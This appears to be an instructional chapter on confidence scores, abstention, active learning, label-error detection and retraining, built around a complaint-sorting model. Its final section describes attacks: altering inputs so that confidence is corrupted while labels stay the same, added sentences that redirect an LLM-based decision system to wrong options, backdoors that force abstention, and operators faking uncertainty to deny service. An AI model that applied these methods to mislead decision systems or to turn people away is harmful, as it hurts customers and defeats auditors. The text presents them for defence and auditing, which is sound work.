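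### Monitoring scores without labels

Checking cases takes time, so a company may want a warning from the scores themselves. The simplest approach is to compare their current distribution with an earlier one. In one test, Kalita and Singh set the threshold for an alarm based on the softmax score using some kinds of image corruption, then tested it on others. The alarm detected corrupted images with a balanced accuracy of 94%, which is the average of the share of corrupted cases that raise an alarm and the share of ordinary cases that don't. An alarm based on whether predictions stayed the same after small changes to the image had a balanced accuracy of 76%.

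Such an alarm works best when the shift affects many inputs. The sorter receives about 2,500 complaints a week. Before the new product, it would have withheld about 235 of them, a number that varies randomly by about 15. The new product adds about 15, which is within the normal range. The company would be much more likely to notice the change if it tracked each product separately.

A change in the scores also doesn't show how much accuracy has fallen. Average thresholded confidence tries to estimate this:

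1. Measure the error rate on labelled cases from familiar conditions.
2. Find the score t that has exactly that share of the labelled cases below it.
3. Compute the scores of the new, unlabelled cases.
4. Report the share of new cases with scores of t or higher as the estimated accuracy.

The sorter misclassified 43 of 1,000 labelled complaints. Suppose 43 of the 1,000 have scores below 0.62, so t is 0.62. If 700 of the next 10,000 complaints score below 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 93%. The complaints below t need not be the ones the model gets wrong, because the method only matches the number of scores below t to the number of errors. This t is separate from the 0.9 threshold for withholding predictions.

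Average thresholded confidence matches the model's accuracy on the familiar cases by construction, however inflated the scores are. Using mean confidence as the estimated accuracy instead repeats any general overconfidence in the model. In Kalita and Singh's test on corrupted photographs, average thresholded confidence had a mean absolute error of 4.9 percentage points, compared with 9.1 points for mean confidence. When they replaced the softmax score with their consistency score, the error rose to 12.4 points. An error of 4.9 points is small enough to reveal a collapse in accuracy, but it is larger than the sorter's entire error rate of 4.3%, so the method might not detect a doubling in the number of errors.

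It also fails when the model is confidently wrong about new inputs. All 300 accepted complaints about the new product have scores of at least 0.9, so with t at 0.62 the estimated accuracy is 100%, but the true accuracy is 60%. The company could choose a separate t for accepted complaints, using the 2% error rate among the labelled ones. If that t were 0.91 and 15 of the 300 complaints scored below it, the estimate would still be 95%.

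Some shifts can't be detected from inputs and scores alone. Suppose the company moves gift-card refunds from billing to a new department. Customers write the same complaints as before, and the model gives them the same labels and scores, so any accuracy estimate based only on the complaints and the model's outputs stays the same. But if 4% of complaints are about gift-card refunds and the model used to label them correctly, its accuracy falls by 4 points. To detect the fall, the company needs someone who knows the new rule to check some of the accepted cases.

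## Choosing what to relabel and retrain on

After a company finds complaints that its model gets wrong, it can pay people to label more of them and train a new version. Unlike flagging or withholding, retraining changes the predictions. The company has to decide which complaints to label, and then whether the new version is good enough to replace the old one.

### Labelling the least confident cases first

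The best-known way to choose cases is uncertainty sampling. The company scores a pool of unlabelled complaints, has people label those with the lowest confidence, retrains the model and repeats. Some versions choose the complaints with the smallest margin or the highest entropy instead. The reasoning is that a label for a complaint scored 0.99 will probably match the model's prediction and change the model little, while a label for one scored 0.5 is more likely to correct it.

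Choosing examples by the model's uncertainty often works better than choosing them at random. In *Active learning for photonic crystals* (2026), where the model predicted numbers rather than classes, uncertainty sampling needed 935 labelled examples on average to match the accuracy of random sampling with 2,500. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) trained language models to choose which of two words fills a blank. Training on a third of the examples, chosen for uncertainty, gave 75.7% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for a random third. In one test in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025), labelling the least confident cases gave a final accuracy of 63.4%, compared with 61.9% for labelling random ones. Labelling the least confident cases had already reached 61.6% with three quarters of the labels, so it saved about a quarter of the labelling.

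Uncertainty sampling can also fail. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, tested eight selection methods with five models and four sets of questions about images. The methods did little or no better than random choice, and sometimes worse. The cause was collective outliers, their term for groups of similar examples that the models could not learn. Some of these questions required reading text in the image, and others required outside knowledge, such as what a car's hood emblem stands for. Collective outliers made up 25% to 30% of VQA-2, the standard set for this task. The models stayed unsure about them, so the selection methods kept choosing them. When the researchers removed half of the pool, mostly these outliers, the methods became two to three times as efficient as random sampling.

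More recent comparisons are also mixed. On tabular data, *probly* found that most of the uncertainty methods it tested did not beat random sampling with an ordinary model, and none beat choosing the cases with the smallest margin under that same model. Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, review earlier surveys that contradict one another, including one study in which random sampling beat most methods in 89% of experiments. They suspect that the results depend on details such as the dataset, the type of model and the number of cases labelled at once. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) reports that the performance of random sampling varies by up to 13% between studies even when the data and settings are the same, and it recommends comparing any method with several random samples.

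The complaint company's equivalent of a collective outlier is an ambiguous complaint, whose text doesn't show which department should handle it. Labelling hundreds more of these would not help. Before it pays to label the complaints the model is least confident about, the company should look at a few dozen of them and leave out the kinds that people can't classify from the text either.

### Dividing a budget of 600 labels

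Uncertainty sampling also misses confident errors, and this weakness matters more in this example. The model misroutes 120 accepted complaints about the new product, all with scores of at least 0.9. If the company labels only withheld complaints, none of these 120 errors enters the training data. The new version would learn from some of the 100 withheld complaints about the product, but those may differ from the misrouted ones.

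Reviewers have already assigned a department to every withheld complaint, but they get some wrong. Suppose the company wants two people to agree on each training label and can afford 600 such labels. The expected results of four ways to spend them are:

| Complaints labelled | Model errors found | Confident errors about the new product |
|---|---|---|
| 600 withheld | 150 | 0 |
| 600 accepted, at random | 12 | 8 |
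| 600 of all complaints, at random | 26 | 7 |
| 200 withheld, 150 accepted about the new product, 250 other accepted | 112 | 60 |

Labelling only withheld complaints finds the most errors, but it misses the model's most serious fault, its confident errors about the new product. The split in the last row finds fewer errors in total but catches half of those confident ones. Its random audit of 250 other accepted complaints finds only one or two errors, but it can reveal a problem nobody has suspected yet. If the company had no suspect region, it should spend the 150 labels for the new product on the random audit too.

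The 600 labelled complaints are no longer typical. The model gets 19% of them wrong, compared with 4.3% of all complaints. To correct for this, the company can divide each error by the probability that its complaint was chosen:

estimated errors = Σ eᵢ / πᵢ,

where eᵢ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability of choosing complaint i. If the company chooses at random within each group, the calculation is:

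| Group | Complaints | Labelled | Weight (1/π) | Errors found | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 1,000 | 200 | 5 | 50 | 250 |
| Accepted, new product | 300 | 150 | 2 | 60 | 120 |
| Other accepted | 8,700 | 250 | 34.8 | 1.7 | 60 |
| All | 10,000 | 600 | – | 112 | 430 |

On average, the weighted total equals the true number of errors, 430. Its standard error is about 53, compared with about 80 for a simple random sample of 600. Most of the uncertainty comes from the last group, where each error found adds 35 to the estimate.

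The weights work only if every complaint had some chance of being chosen. A rule that always takes the lowest scores gives all the other complaints a probability of zero, and no weight can correct for their absence. In *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) suggest ignoring the rule with a small fixed probability and choosing a case at random instead.

They also derive weights for a company that labels cases one at a time and updates its choices as it goes. If M of N cases will be labelled, and the m-th had a probability qₘ of being the next choice, its weight is

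vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1).

If 600 of 10,000 complaints are labelled, and the first one chosen was five times as likely as average to be picked, it gets a weight of about 0.25. If every remaining complaint is equally likely to be picked at each step, all the weights are 1.

Weights that correct an error estimate can make training worse. When Farquhar and colleagues trained models with them, linear regression improved but neural networks did slightly worse in most tests. They explain that a network fits its training cases too closely, which makes its errors look rarer than they are, while choosing hard cases makes errors look more common. The two biases partly cancel, and the weights remove only the second. In the complaint example, weighting would also make each ordinary accepted complaint count 17 times as much as one about the new product, so the model would learn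 less from the new-product labels the company paid for. The company should use the weights to estimate error rates, and train with them only if that improves results on separate test cases.

### Hard, ambiguous and mislabelled examples

Some examples are hard for a model because their recorded labels are wrong. Swayamdipta and colleagues look for them by saving the probability that the model gives to the recorded label after each of E passes through the training data. For each example, they compute the mean and the standard deviation of these probabilities:

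μ = (1/E) Σₑ pₑ(recorded label), σ = √[(1/E) Σₑ (pₑ(recorded label) − μ)²].

They call μ the confidence and σ the variability. This "confidence" differs from an ordinary confidence score because it concerns the recorded label, whether or not the model predicts it. Three invented complaints show the main patterns:

| Probability of the recorded label over five passes | μ | σ | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
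| 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | Easy |
| 0.20, 0.70, 0.40, 0.90, 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.24 | Ambiguous |
| 0.05, 0.03, 0.04, 0.02, 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 | Hard |

In the word-choice task, training on only the most ambiguous third of the examples gave 78.7% accuracy, close to the full set's 79.7%. The easiest third gave only 69.4%. Training still required some easy examples, however. When the experimenters kept only the most ambiguous 17%, the model performed no better than chance, and replacing a tenth of those with easy examples made training work again. Because computing μ and σ requires labels, a company can use this method to decide which existing labels to check, but not what to label first.

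The hard examples, which have low μ and low σ, are the ones to check for wrong labels. In the word-choice task, a simple classifier based on μ flagged 31 of about 40,000 labels as probably wrong. People judged 67% of the flagged examples they checked to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the unflagged ones. For a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 76% and 4%. However, the examples that made uncertainty sampling fail in the image-question study also had low μ and low σ, and few of them had wrong labels. A person therefore has to check the examples, because μ and σ alone can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that the model can't learn.

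### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a method that also estimates how many labels are wrong. It works with any classifier that produces probabilities:

1. Split the data into parts, such as five. Train on four parts and compute probabilities for the fifth, until every example has probabilities from a model that never saw its label.
2. For each class j, set a threshold tⱼ equal to the average probability of j among examples labelled j.
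3. Assign each example to the class whose probability reaches that class's threshold. If several do, take the most probable one, and if none does, leave the example out.
4. For every pair of classes, count the examples labelled i but assigned to j. Scale up the counts to include the examples left out.
5. Flag the examples whose assigned class differs from their label, or rank all examples by how far the probability of the label falls below that of the best alternative.

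Suppose the thresholds are 0.90 for billing and 0.70 for delivery. A complaint labelled "billing" with a delivery probability of 0.72 is suspect, but one labelled "delivery" with a billing probability of 0.75 isn't, because the billing threshold is higher to account for the high probabilities the model often gives billing. If 3,000 complaints have the label "billing", and the method assigns 2,000 of them to billing, 40 to delivery and none to other labels, it estimates that 3,000 × 40/2,040, or about 59, should be labelled "delivery".

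Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied the method to ten widely used datasets and showed flagged examples to five people each. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it:

| Dataset | Flags checked | Confirmed as wrong | Estimated share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
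| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 55% | 2.90% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 75% | 10.12% |

On average across the ten datasets, reviewers confirmed 51% of the flags, and at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The ImageNet results show why a flag should lead to a check rather than an automatic change. The method suggested a new label for each of the 5,440 flagged photographs, but a majority of reviewers agreed with the suggestion for only 1,428. Changing every flagged label would have replaced 2,524 labels that reviewers considered right. For the remaining photographs, reviewers chose both labels, chose neither, or disagreed with each other.

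Flags are more reliable when wrong labels are common. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), 92% to 97% of the flags were right on versions of CIFAR-10 with many wrong labels. On a clean set with 100 classes, the method still flagged 4.6% of the labels.

The estimates also assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, not on the particular example. This assumption often fails. If staff file every gift-card complaint under billing, for instance, the model learns their mistake. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports a check of all 400,000 labels in a collection of scanned documents, which took seven volunteers about two years and found about 10.5% of the labels wrong. Many errors followed a pattern. For example, 84% of the documents moved from "letter" to another category were memos.

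On the 40,000 test pages, confident learning found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the labels that people had judged wrong or doubtful, depending on the model. The most accurate model found the fewest. The test pages included 54 copies of a notice that an image was unavailable, most of them labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for every copy. A low number of flags is therefore weak evidence that labels are good. The complaint company should write down which complaints belong to each department, then check both the flagged labels and a random sample of labels against those rules.

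Correcting labels by hand can be worth the effort. Retraining on the corrected collection raised every model's average per-category accuracy on documents from other sources by 1.6 to 9.6 points. But *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) warns that relabelling can also go wrong, so the company should keep the old label and have a second person confirm each change.

### Pseudo-labels

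Because human labels are expensive, a company may be tempted to train on the model's own confident predictions instead, which is called pseudo-labelling. The model labels new cases, the system keeps the labels with scores above a threshold, and the next version trains on them as if people had supplied them. Some methods use one fixed threshold, and others adjust it for each class or as training proceeds.

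If the complaint company used all 9,000 accepted predictions in this way, 98% of the labels would be right. However, 40% of the labels for the 300 complaints about the new product would be wrong. Each wrong label would match the model's existing prediction, so training on it would make the model more confident in the error. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) calls this confirmation bias. A stricter threshold helps only if the wrong predictions have lower scores than the right ones, and here many of the wrong ones would still pass.

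Even correct pseudo-labels may add little. In *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026), 95% to 98% of the accepted pseudo-labels were correct, but they did not consistently improve the classifier. The confident cases were mostly easy, distinctive skies, but the classifier needed examples of mixed clouds.

Language models can reinforce their own errors in the same way. Some training methods sample several answers to a question and reward the model for agreeing with the most common one. If that answer is wrong, each round of training makes it more common, as *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Wrong majorities become much more frequent as questions get harder. The paper's method checks answers with an outside tool and gives verified ones more weight in the vote. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) trains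 a separate classifier to select good reasoning instead of relying on the model's own confidence.

Better calibration can also limit the damage. *ADAPT* (2025), which studies malware detectors as software changes over time, uses mixup for this. Mixup blends two training examples and their labels, for instance 70% of a malicious program and 30% of a harmless one, which discourages extreme scores. This helps reduce general overconfidence but adds no information about a new kind of case.

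The complaint company can best protect itself by not pseudo-labelling the kinds of complaint it suspects the model gets wrong. If it labels 150 of the accepted new-product complaints by hand and pseudo-labels the other 150, it will correct about 60 of the model's errors and repeat about 60 others in the training data. For other complaints, it could keep a pseudo-label only if the department that received the complaint also resolved it, since that evidence comes from outside the model. People should also check a random sample of the pseudo-labels before each round of training.

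### Testing the new version

The company has to refit the calibration and threshold for the retrained model, using a random sample of new complaints. The 600 training complaints are unsuitable because the model was trained on them and because they include far more difficult cases than usual.

If the company skips this step, it can misjudge the new version. Suppose the old version had 90% coverage and a selective risk of 2.0% at a threshold of 0.9. At the same threshold, the new version has 95% coverage and a risk of 2.2%, so it looks worse. Raising the threshold to 0.94 brings its coverage back to 90% and lowers its risk to 1.5%, so it is better than the old version at the same coverage.

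After fixing the new threshold, the company should test the suspect region on complaints that were not used in training or calibration and are not near-copies of training cases. Larson and Leach found that 35% of the test pages in their collection had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, often the same form filled in differently. Complaints written from a template could cause the same problem. If people check 100 accepted new-product complaints and find 2 errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 6%. That is strong evidence of improvement from 40%, but it doesn't show that the region is now as safe as the others. The company should also check the region's coverage, in case the new version withholds most complaints about the product.

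The repair may also have caused new errors on complaints about other products. To check, the company can run both versions on the same 1,000 random complaints about those products. Suppose the new version corrects 15 of the old version's errors but gets 12 complaints wrong that the old version got right. The net gain is 0.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to +1.3. A serious overall loss is unlikely, but results could still be worse for a small group, such as Spanish complaints, so each such group needs its own sample.

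People should check the labels in these tests as well. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models were better than smaller ones at reproducing wrong test labels, but worse at predicting the corrected ones. So a new version could seem more accurate partly because it has learned the staff's filing mistakes.

Until a new version passes, the company can send every complaint about the new product to a reviewer. This adds 300 reviews per 10,000 complaints, and if reviewers get 4% of them wrong, it removes 108 of the 120 errors.

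## Attacks on the score and misuse of abstention

Some people would gain from causing the complaint sorter's errors on purpose, though so far nobody has. Once a company acts on a confidence score, they can target the score as well as the prediction. A fraudster may want a wrong prediction accepted without a check. A competitor may want right predictions withheld so that customers have to wait, or may fill the review queue until the staff stop reading carefully. The company running the model can also cheat by making the model look uncertain about people the company would rather not serve.

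### Changing the score but not the label

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered to mislead a model, often so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. To change the predicted label, the attacker has to move the input across the boundary between two classes. Changing only the confidence score requires a smaller change to the input, moving it towards the boundary to lower the score or away from it to raise the score.

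Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, used this to corrupt the confidence of image classifiers. Their method lowers the score of right predictions and raises the score of wrong ones. If a change would alter the label, the method tries a smaller change. The results for one network on ImageNet were:

| Largest change to a pixel (scale of 0 to 1) | Accuracy | Selective risk averaged over all coverage levels |
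|---|---|---|
| None | 76.01% | 7.0% |
| 0.0005 | 76.01% | 14.2% |
| 0.005 | 76.01% | 43.7% |
| 0.05 | 76.01% | 45.7% |

A random score would give an average risk of 24%, and the worst possible score about 58%, so the attacked score was much worse than a random one. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels of brightness, so it would round away the smallest of these changes, but a change of 0.005 is only about one level.

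This attack leaves every label unchanged, so the accuracy column stays the same and an accuracy test can't reveal the attack. Hiding the scores doesn't prevent it, because the attacker in this experiment saw only the network's labels and worked out the changes on ten other networks of the same design. The attack was weaker against a network of a different design, where a change of 0.005 raised the average risk from 6.9% to 18.5%.

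Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, a network trained to abstain, this time with full access to the model. Before the attack, one version of the network accepted 77.8% of small photographs with a selective risk of 0.67%. The attack raised the risk to 8.29% at the same coverage. The model was wrong on 6.46% of all the photographs, so the highest possible risk at that coverage is 8.30%, which means that nearly every error was now in the accepted group.

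If this happened to the complaint sorter, all 430 errors would be among the 9,000 accepted complaints, and the selective risk would be 4.8% instead of 2%. Staff would review 1,000 complaints that the model had already sorted correctly. If they got 4% of those wrong, the company would have 470 errors, 40 more than without a threshold.

An outsider could rarely do this much damage, because they would have to alter every input and know which predictions were wrong, whereas a fraudster needs to alter only one input and already knows the right answer. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, 2024) reports that attacks of this kind need only a small number of queries to the model, and that both existing defences and those designed for them still have significant limitations.

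### Adding a sentence to change the decision

With text, an attacker can add an innocent-looking sentence. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *JevOut*, tested this on four decision systems, including Jev. For each question that a system had answered correctly, they chose one wrong option in advance and looked for background details that would make the system select it. The question and the options stayed the same, and a language model checked that each addition sounded natural and left the right answer unchanged. The results for Jev's 508 correct decisions were:

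| Text added | Decisions redirected to the chosen wrong option |
|---|---|
| One sentence, written without knowing the chosen option | 2.2% |
| One sentence, written to favor the chosen option | 16.9% |
| Up to 64 separate attempts | 48.0% |
| Up to 64 attempts, building on the most promising ones | 61.4% |

The last figure, 61.4%, which Tang and Zheng also cite in their audit, counts a decision as redirected if any of the attempts worked. It therefore measures what a persistent attacker can achieve, not the chance that a typical extra sentence changes the answer. The figure for a neutral sentence is much closer to the rate at which Jev's decisions change when the same question is asked twice, which was up to 1.33% in a study that Tang and Zheng report.

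A confidence threshold would stop only some of these errors. In 229 of the 312 redirected decisions, at least one successful addition led Jev to give the wrong option a probability of 0.7 or more. High initial confidence gave limited protection, as the additions redirected 45.5% of the 290 decisions that Jev had first made with a probability of at least 0.9.

Some of the additions may have made the wrong option reasonable. Three people independently judged 250 successful additions from all four systems. At least two of the three found 91.6% of the additions natural, consistent with the original answer and free of decisive new evidence. If the same share holds for Jev, about 56% of its decisions could be successfully attacked with additions that meet these criteria.

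The attacks' success also depended on the task. They redirected 40% of Jev's decisions about legal arguments but 86% of its decisions about which software tool to use next. Choosing a tool resembles choosing a department for a complaint, and a customer could similarly try different wordings to get a complaint sent to the department that pays refunds fastest.

Instructing the model what to answer seems to work less well than adding background details, as Xu and colleagues did. Tang and Zheng cite a study of prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in the input. The attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time, or 3.5% when the attacker used Jev's scores to improve them. The tests differed too much for a direct comparison, but a filter that checks only for suspicious instructions would miss the added background details.

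### Flooding the review queue

An attacker can also do harm by sending inputs that the model will withhold, which adds to the reviewer's workload. If the model withholds 50 complaints a day and the reviewer can check 60, an attacker who sends 8 more doubtful ones a day raises the average wait from 30 minutes to almost three hours. If the reviewer reads faster to keep up, they miss more errors, even though the model's accuracy and selective risk on genuine complaints don't change.

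Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, studied attacks that make a system abstain. Their systems use a certifier, a program that tries to prove that no small change to an input could change its label, and abstain when the proof fails. An attacker can add a small number of altered examples to the training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness that takes effect only when an input contains a particular mark. The certifier then fails on marked inputs, and the system sends them to its fallback, such as a human reviewer.

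With 1% of the training data altered, the attack reduced the share of inputs that the certifier could approve by up to 95 percentage points. Ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor, because the test inputs don't contain the mark. Lorenz and colleagues adapted several existing backdoor defences and found that they had little or no effect. A company with a simple confidence threshold has the same weakness if its reviewers can't handle a large increase in withheld cases, although it doesn't face this exact attack.

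### When the operator fakes uncertainty

A company can use abstention to refuse service without admitting it. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. A regulator might notice if the lender rejected them openly, so it labels them "uncertain" and sends them through a long review with burdensome requirements until many give up.

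To show that this is possible, they retrained models so that the right label kept only a small lead for a chosen group. With two classes, the target could be 0.6 for the right label and 0.4 for the other. The prediction stays the same, but a threshold of 0.9 withholds it. In the table, each pair of figures shows the values before and after this retraining:

| Task | Group made to look uncertain | Accuracy for the group | ECE for all cases | Gap between accuracy and confidence in the affected bin |
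|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a loan be repaid? | Under 35, credit score below 600, home improvement loan | 93.6% and 93.7% | 0.009 and 0.029 | 0.11 |
| Age group from a photograph | White men | 61.7% and 61.8% | 0.067 and 0.173 | 0.33 |
| Type of object in a photograph | Willow trees | 92.0% and 92.2% | 0.066 and 0.182 | 0.58 |

Accuracy barely changed, so an audit of accuracy would find nothing wrong. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose in all three cases. Willows made up only 1% of the photographs, and changing the scores of 1% of cases can raise the ECE by at most 0.02. Most of the 0.116 increase must therefore have come from other photographs, whose calibration the retraining also disturbed. A careful operator could probably make the increase much smaller by recalibrating those other scores, so an auditor should check each bin separately.

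The sign of faked uncertainty is that the model is right far more often than its confidence scores imply. Low coverage for one group isn't proof of dishonesty, since a threshold can treat groups unequally without anyone intending it.

### Verifying the scores without seeing the model

An auditor could check for that sign by running the model on labelled cases, but a company may refuse to hand over its model, and it could supply false scores if it ran the test itself. Rabanser and colleagues solve this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Their scheme has four steps:

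1. The company commits to a model, which means that it can't swap in another one later without detection.
2. The auditor supplies labelled reference cases. The company runs the model on them and proves that the probabilities came from the committed model.
3. The company sorts the cases into bins by confidence and adds up the confidence and the number of right predictions in each bin, while keeping all these values hidden.
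4. The company proves whether |accuracy − mean confidence| is within a publicly agreed tolerance α in every bin. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

A pass proves that the committed model's scores were close enough to its accuracy on the reference cases. It gives no information about a group that those cases leave out. Suppose α is 0.05, and one bin contains 200 ordinary cases with a confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 60%. If the bin also contains 200 cases from the mistreated group, with the same confidence but 94% accuracy, the gap is 0.17 and the model fails. With only 20 cases from that group, the gap is 0.03 and the model passes. In the experiments, too, detection became less reliable as the experimenters removed more of the group from the reference data.

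Failing the audit doesn't prove bad intent, because a model can be poorly calibrated by accident. The scheme assumes that the company calibrated its model properly beforehand, and Rabanser and colleagues treat a failure as a reason to investigate. A company with bad intent could also pass. If it gave its model poor data about a group, the model's accuracy and confidence could fall together for that group. Its confidence scores would still reflect its accuracy, but the group would face more reviews. The company must also prove that it uses the committed model for real applicants, since the audit covers only the reference cases.

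The time and communication a proof needs depend on the size of the model. On a laptop, the proof for the loan model took 0.42 seconds and 2.8 megabytes of communication per reference case, or about 7 minutes for 1,000 cases. The proof for the age-estimation model would take an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per case, or almost four days for 1,000 cases.

### Training against attacks

The usual defence against adversarial inputs is adversarial training, which alters training examples to mislead the model and teaches it to label them correctly anyway. This can make labels harder to change without making the scores more useful. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared six existing methods with their own, evidential adversarial training, on CIFAR-10. Four of the results, averaged over ordinary and attacked images, were:

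| Training method | Accuracy | AUGRC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 68.1% | 7.85% |
| IKL-AT | 69.9% | 8.00% |
| TRADES-AWP | 70.3% | 7.68% |
| Evidential adversarial training | 71.8% | 6.52% |

The AUGRC averages accepted errors over all coverage levels, so higher accuracy should lower it. The result for IKL-AT therefore means that its scores separated right from wrong predictions less well than those of standard adversarial training. In one set of tests under attack, IKL-AT could accept only 23% of images at a selective risk of 5%, meaning that 5% of the accepted images were mislabelled. It labelled about 55% of the attacked images correctly, so a perfect confidence score would have let it accept 58% at the same risk.

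In evidential adversarial training, the network outputs an amount of evidence for each class instead of a logit. If αⱼ is the evidence for class j plus 1, the probability of class j is αⱼ / Σₖ αₖ. Evidence of 17, 0 and 0 gives the first class a probability of 0.90, while evidence of 1.7, 0 and 0 gives it 0.57. Training penalizes changes in ln αⱼ when the input is altered. If an attack changes each ln αⱼ by at most ρ, it can multiply a probability by at most e^(2ρ). With ρ = 0.05, a score of 0.80 could rise to at most 0.88, below a threshold of 0.9. Training encourages small changes in ln αⱼ but doesn't guarantee them.

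This method had the best results in the comparison, but it isn't a complete defence. With basic image preparation, it labelled 88.2% of ordinary images and 55.4% of attacked ones correctly. Ordinary training can reach about 95% on ordinary images, so a company that faces few attacks would accept more errors on those images for protection it rarely needs. The main tests also used attacks that try to change the label, so they give weaker evidence of protection against attacks on the score. The method requires retraining, which changes some predictions.

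### The price of abstaining more

A company that keeps its model can raise the threshold instead. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, prove that this involves a trade-off. They define two kinds of error:

- Nominal error is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets wrong or abstains on.
- Adversarial error is the share of attacked inputs that the model gets wrong and doesn't abstain on.

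If the boundary between two classes stays fixed and the model abstains on a larger region, nominal error rises because the region now includes some ordinary inputs that the model would have labelled correctly. Adversarial error falls because the region also includes some attacked inputs that the model would have labelled wrongly.

The result depends on counting every abstention on an ordinary input as an error. At a threshold of 0.9, the complaint sorter's nominal error of 11.8% consists of 430 wrong predictions and 750 right ones that it withholds. At 0.95, the nominal error rises to about 16.5%, although accepted errors fall from 180 to about 150. The theorem therefore means that gaining protection by abstaining more requires extra reviews, not that it makes a model less accurate. A better model or score could still improve both measures.

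In *Playing it Safe*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) quantified a similar trade-off for a model that abstains near the boundary. Suppose a model misclassifies 5% of inputs, correctly classifies 25% that are close enough to the boundary for an attacker to push across, and correctly classifies the other 70%, which are out of reach. Without abstention, the nominal error is 5% and the adversarial error can be as high as 30%. If the model abstains on every input that close to the boundary, the nominal error is 30% and the adversarial error is at most 5%. But measuring the distance to the boundary takes a lot of computation, because the system has to simulate an attack on every input.

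### Why a detector is not an easy way out

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten proposed detectors and concluded that recognizing deliberately altered inputs was much harder than researchers had thought, though it seems easier than labelling them correctly. Many of the detectors failed even against attackers who didn't know which one was in use.

Tramèr (2021) gives a mathematical reason in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. Suppose a system with a detector labels a particular image correctly, and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within a distance ε. Then someone could build a classifier that correctly labels every version within ε/2. When the system rejects an altered image, the classifier searches within ε/2 of it for an image that the system accepts, and uses that label. The search always succeeds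 because the system accepts the original image, which is within ε/2. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so its label must be right.

The search would take far too long to build a better classifier in practice, but the reasoning can be used to test whether claims about detectors are believable. A detector that protects 90% of CIFAR-10 images against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel implies a classifier that protects 90% against changes of up to 4/255, while the best known classifier at the time protected about 79%. When Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. By then, newer attacks had already defeated many of these detectors.

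The argument doesn't show that detection is impossible, and a detector may still catch careless attackers. But a company shouldn't expect a detector to stop an attacker who knows about it, unless the company would believe a similar claim about a classifier.

### Practical checks and their costs

The company should measure selective risk and coverage under attack, at the threshold it plans to use. The test attack should try to make the model wrong while keeping its score above the threshold, because an attack that only changes the label may produce low-scoring predictions, which the system would withhold. With a model like Jev, 64 attempts on each of 500 complaints would cost little more than a dollar in fees for the model itself. It would cost more to have people check that the right department hadn't changed, since three people spending a minute on each of 250 altered complaints would need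 about 12 hours in total. Even if the model withstands these attacks, a stronger one may succeed.

To protect its reviewers, the company can cap the number of withheld complaints it reviews from each account per day. Suppose the queue receives 50 genuine complaints a day, reviewers can handle 60, and an attacker with 10 accounts sends another 200 doubtful ones. If the company picks cases at random, it reviews only about 12 of the genuine complaints without a cap. With a cap of two per account, only 20 of the attacker's complaints enter the queue, and the company reviews about 43 genuine ones. The cap delays honest customers who have several problems at once, and an attacker can get around it by opening more accounts.

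Checking a random sample of reviews a second time can also reveal hurried reading. Checking three a day takes about 18 minutes. Over 20 working days, the 60 reviews sampled would contain about 2 errors if reviewers were getting 4% of cases wrong, and about 12 if haste had raised that to 20%.

Logging every score with the sender, the time and the model version can reveal someone who is testing the system, for example by sending many versions of one complaint with slowly rising scores. The logs contain customers' private information, so the company has to protect and eventually delete them. Staff will also spend time on false alarms, such as a frustrated customer who keeps rewriting the same complaint. If an attacker practises on a different model, those attempts won't appear in the logs.

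Finally, the company can hide exact scores from people who don't need them, but this gives only modest protection. Xu and colleagues tested 140 of Jev's decisions, and the share they redirected was 7.1 percentage points higher when the search for additions used the probabilities than when it used only the chosen label. Customers who can't see the score also lose a warning that a prediction may be wrong. Reviewers may need exact values to decide which cases to read first, and an outside auditor needs either the values or a cryptographic proof about them to check whether the company is faking uncertainty.
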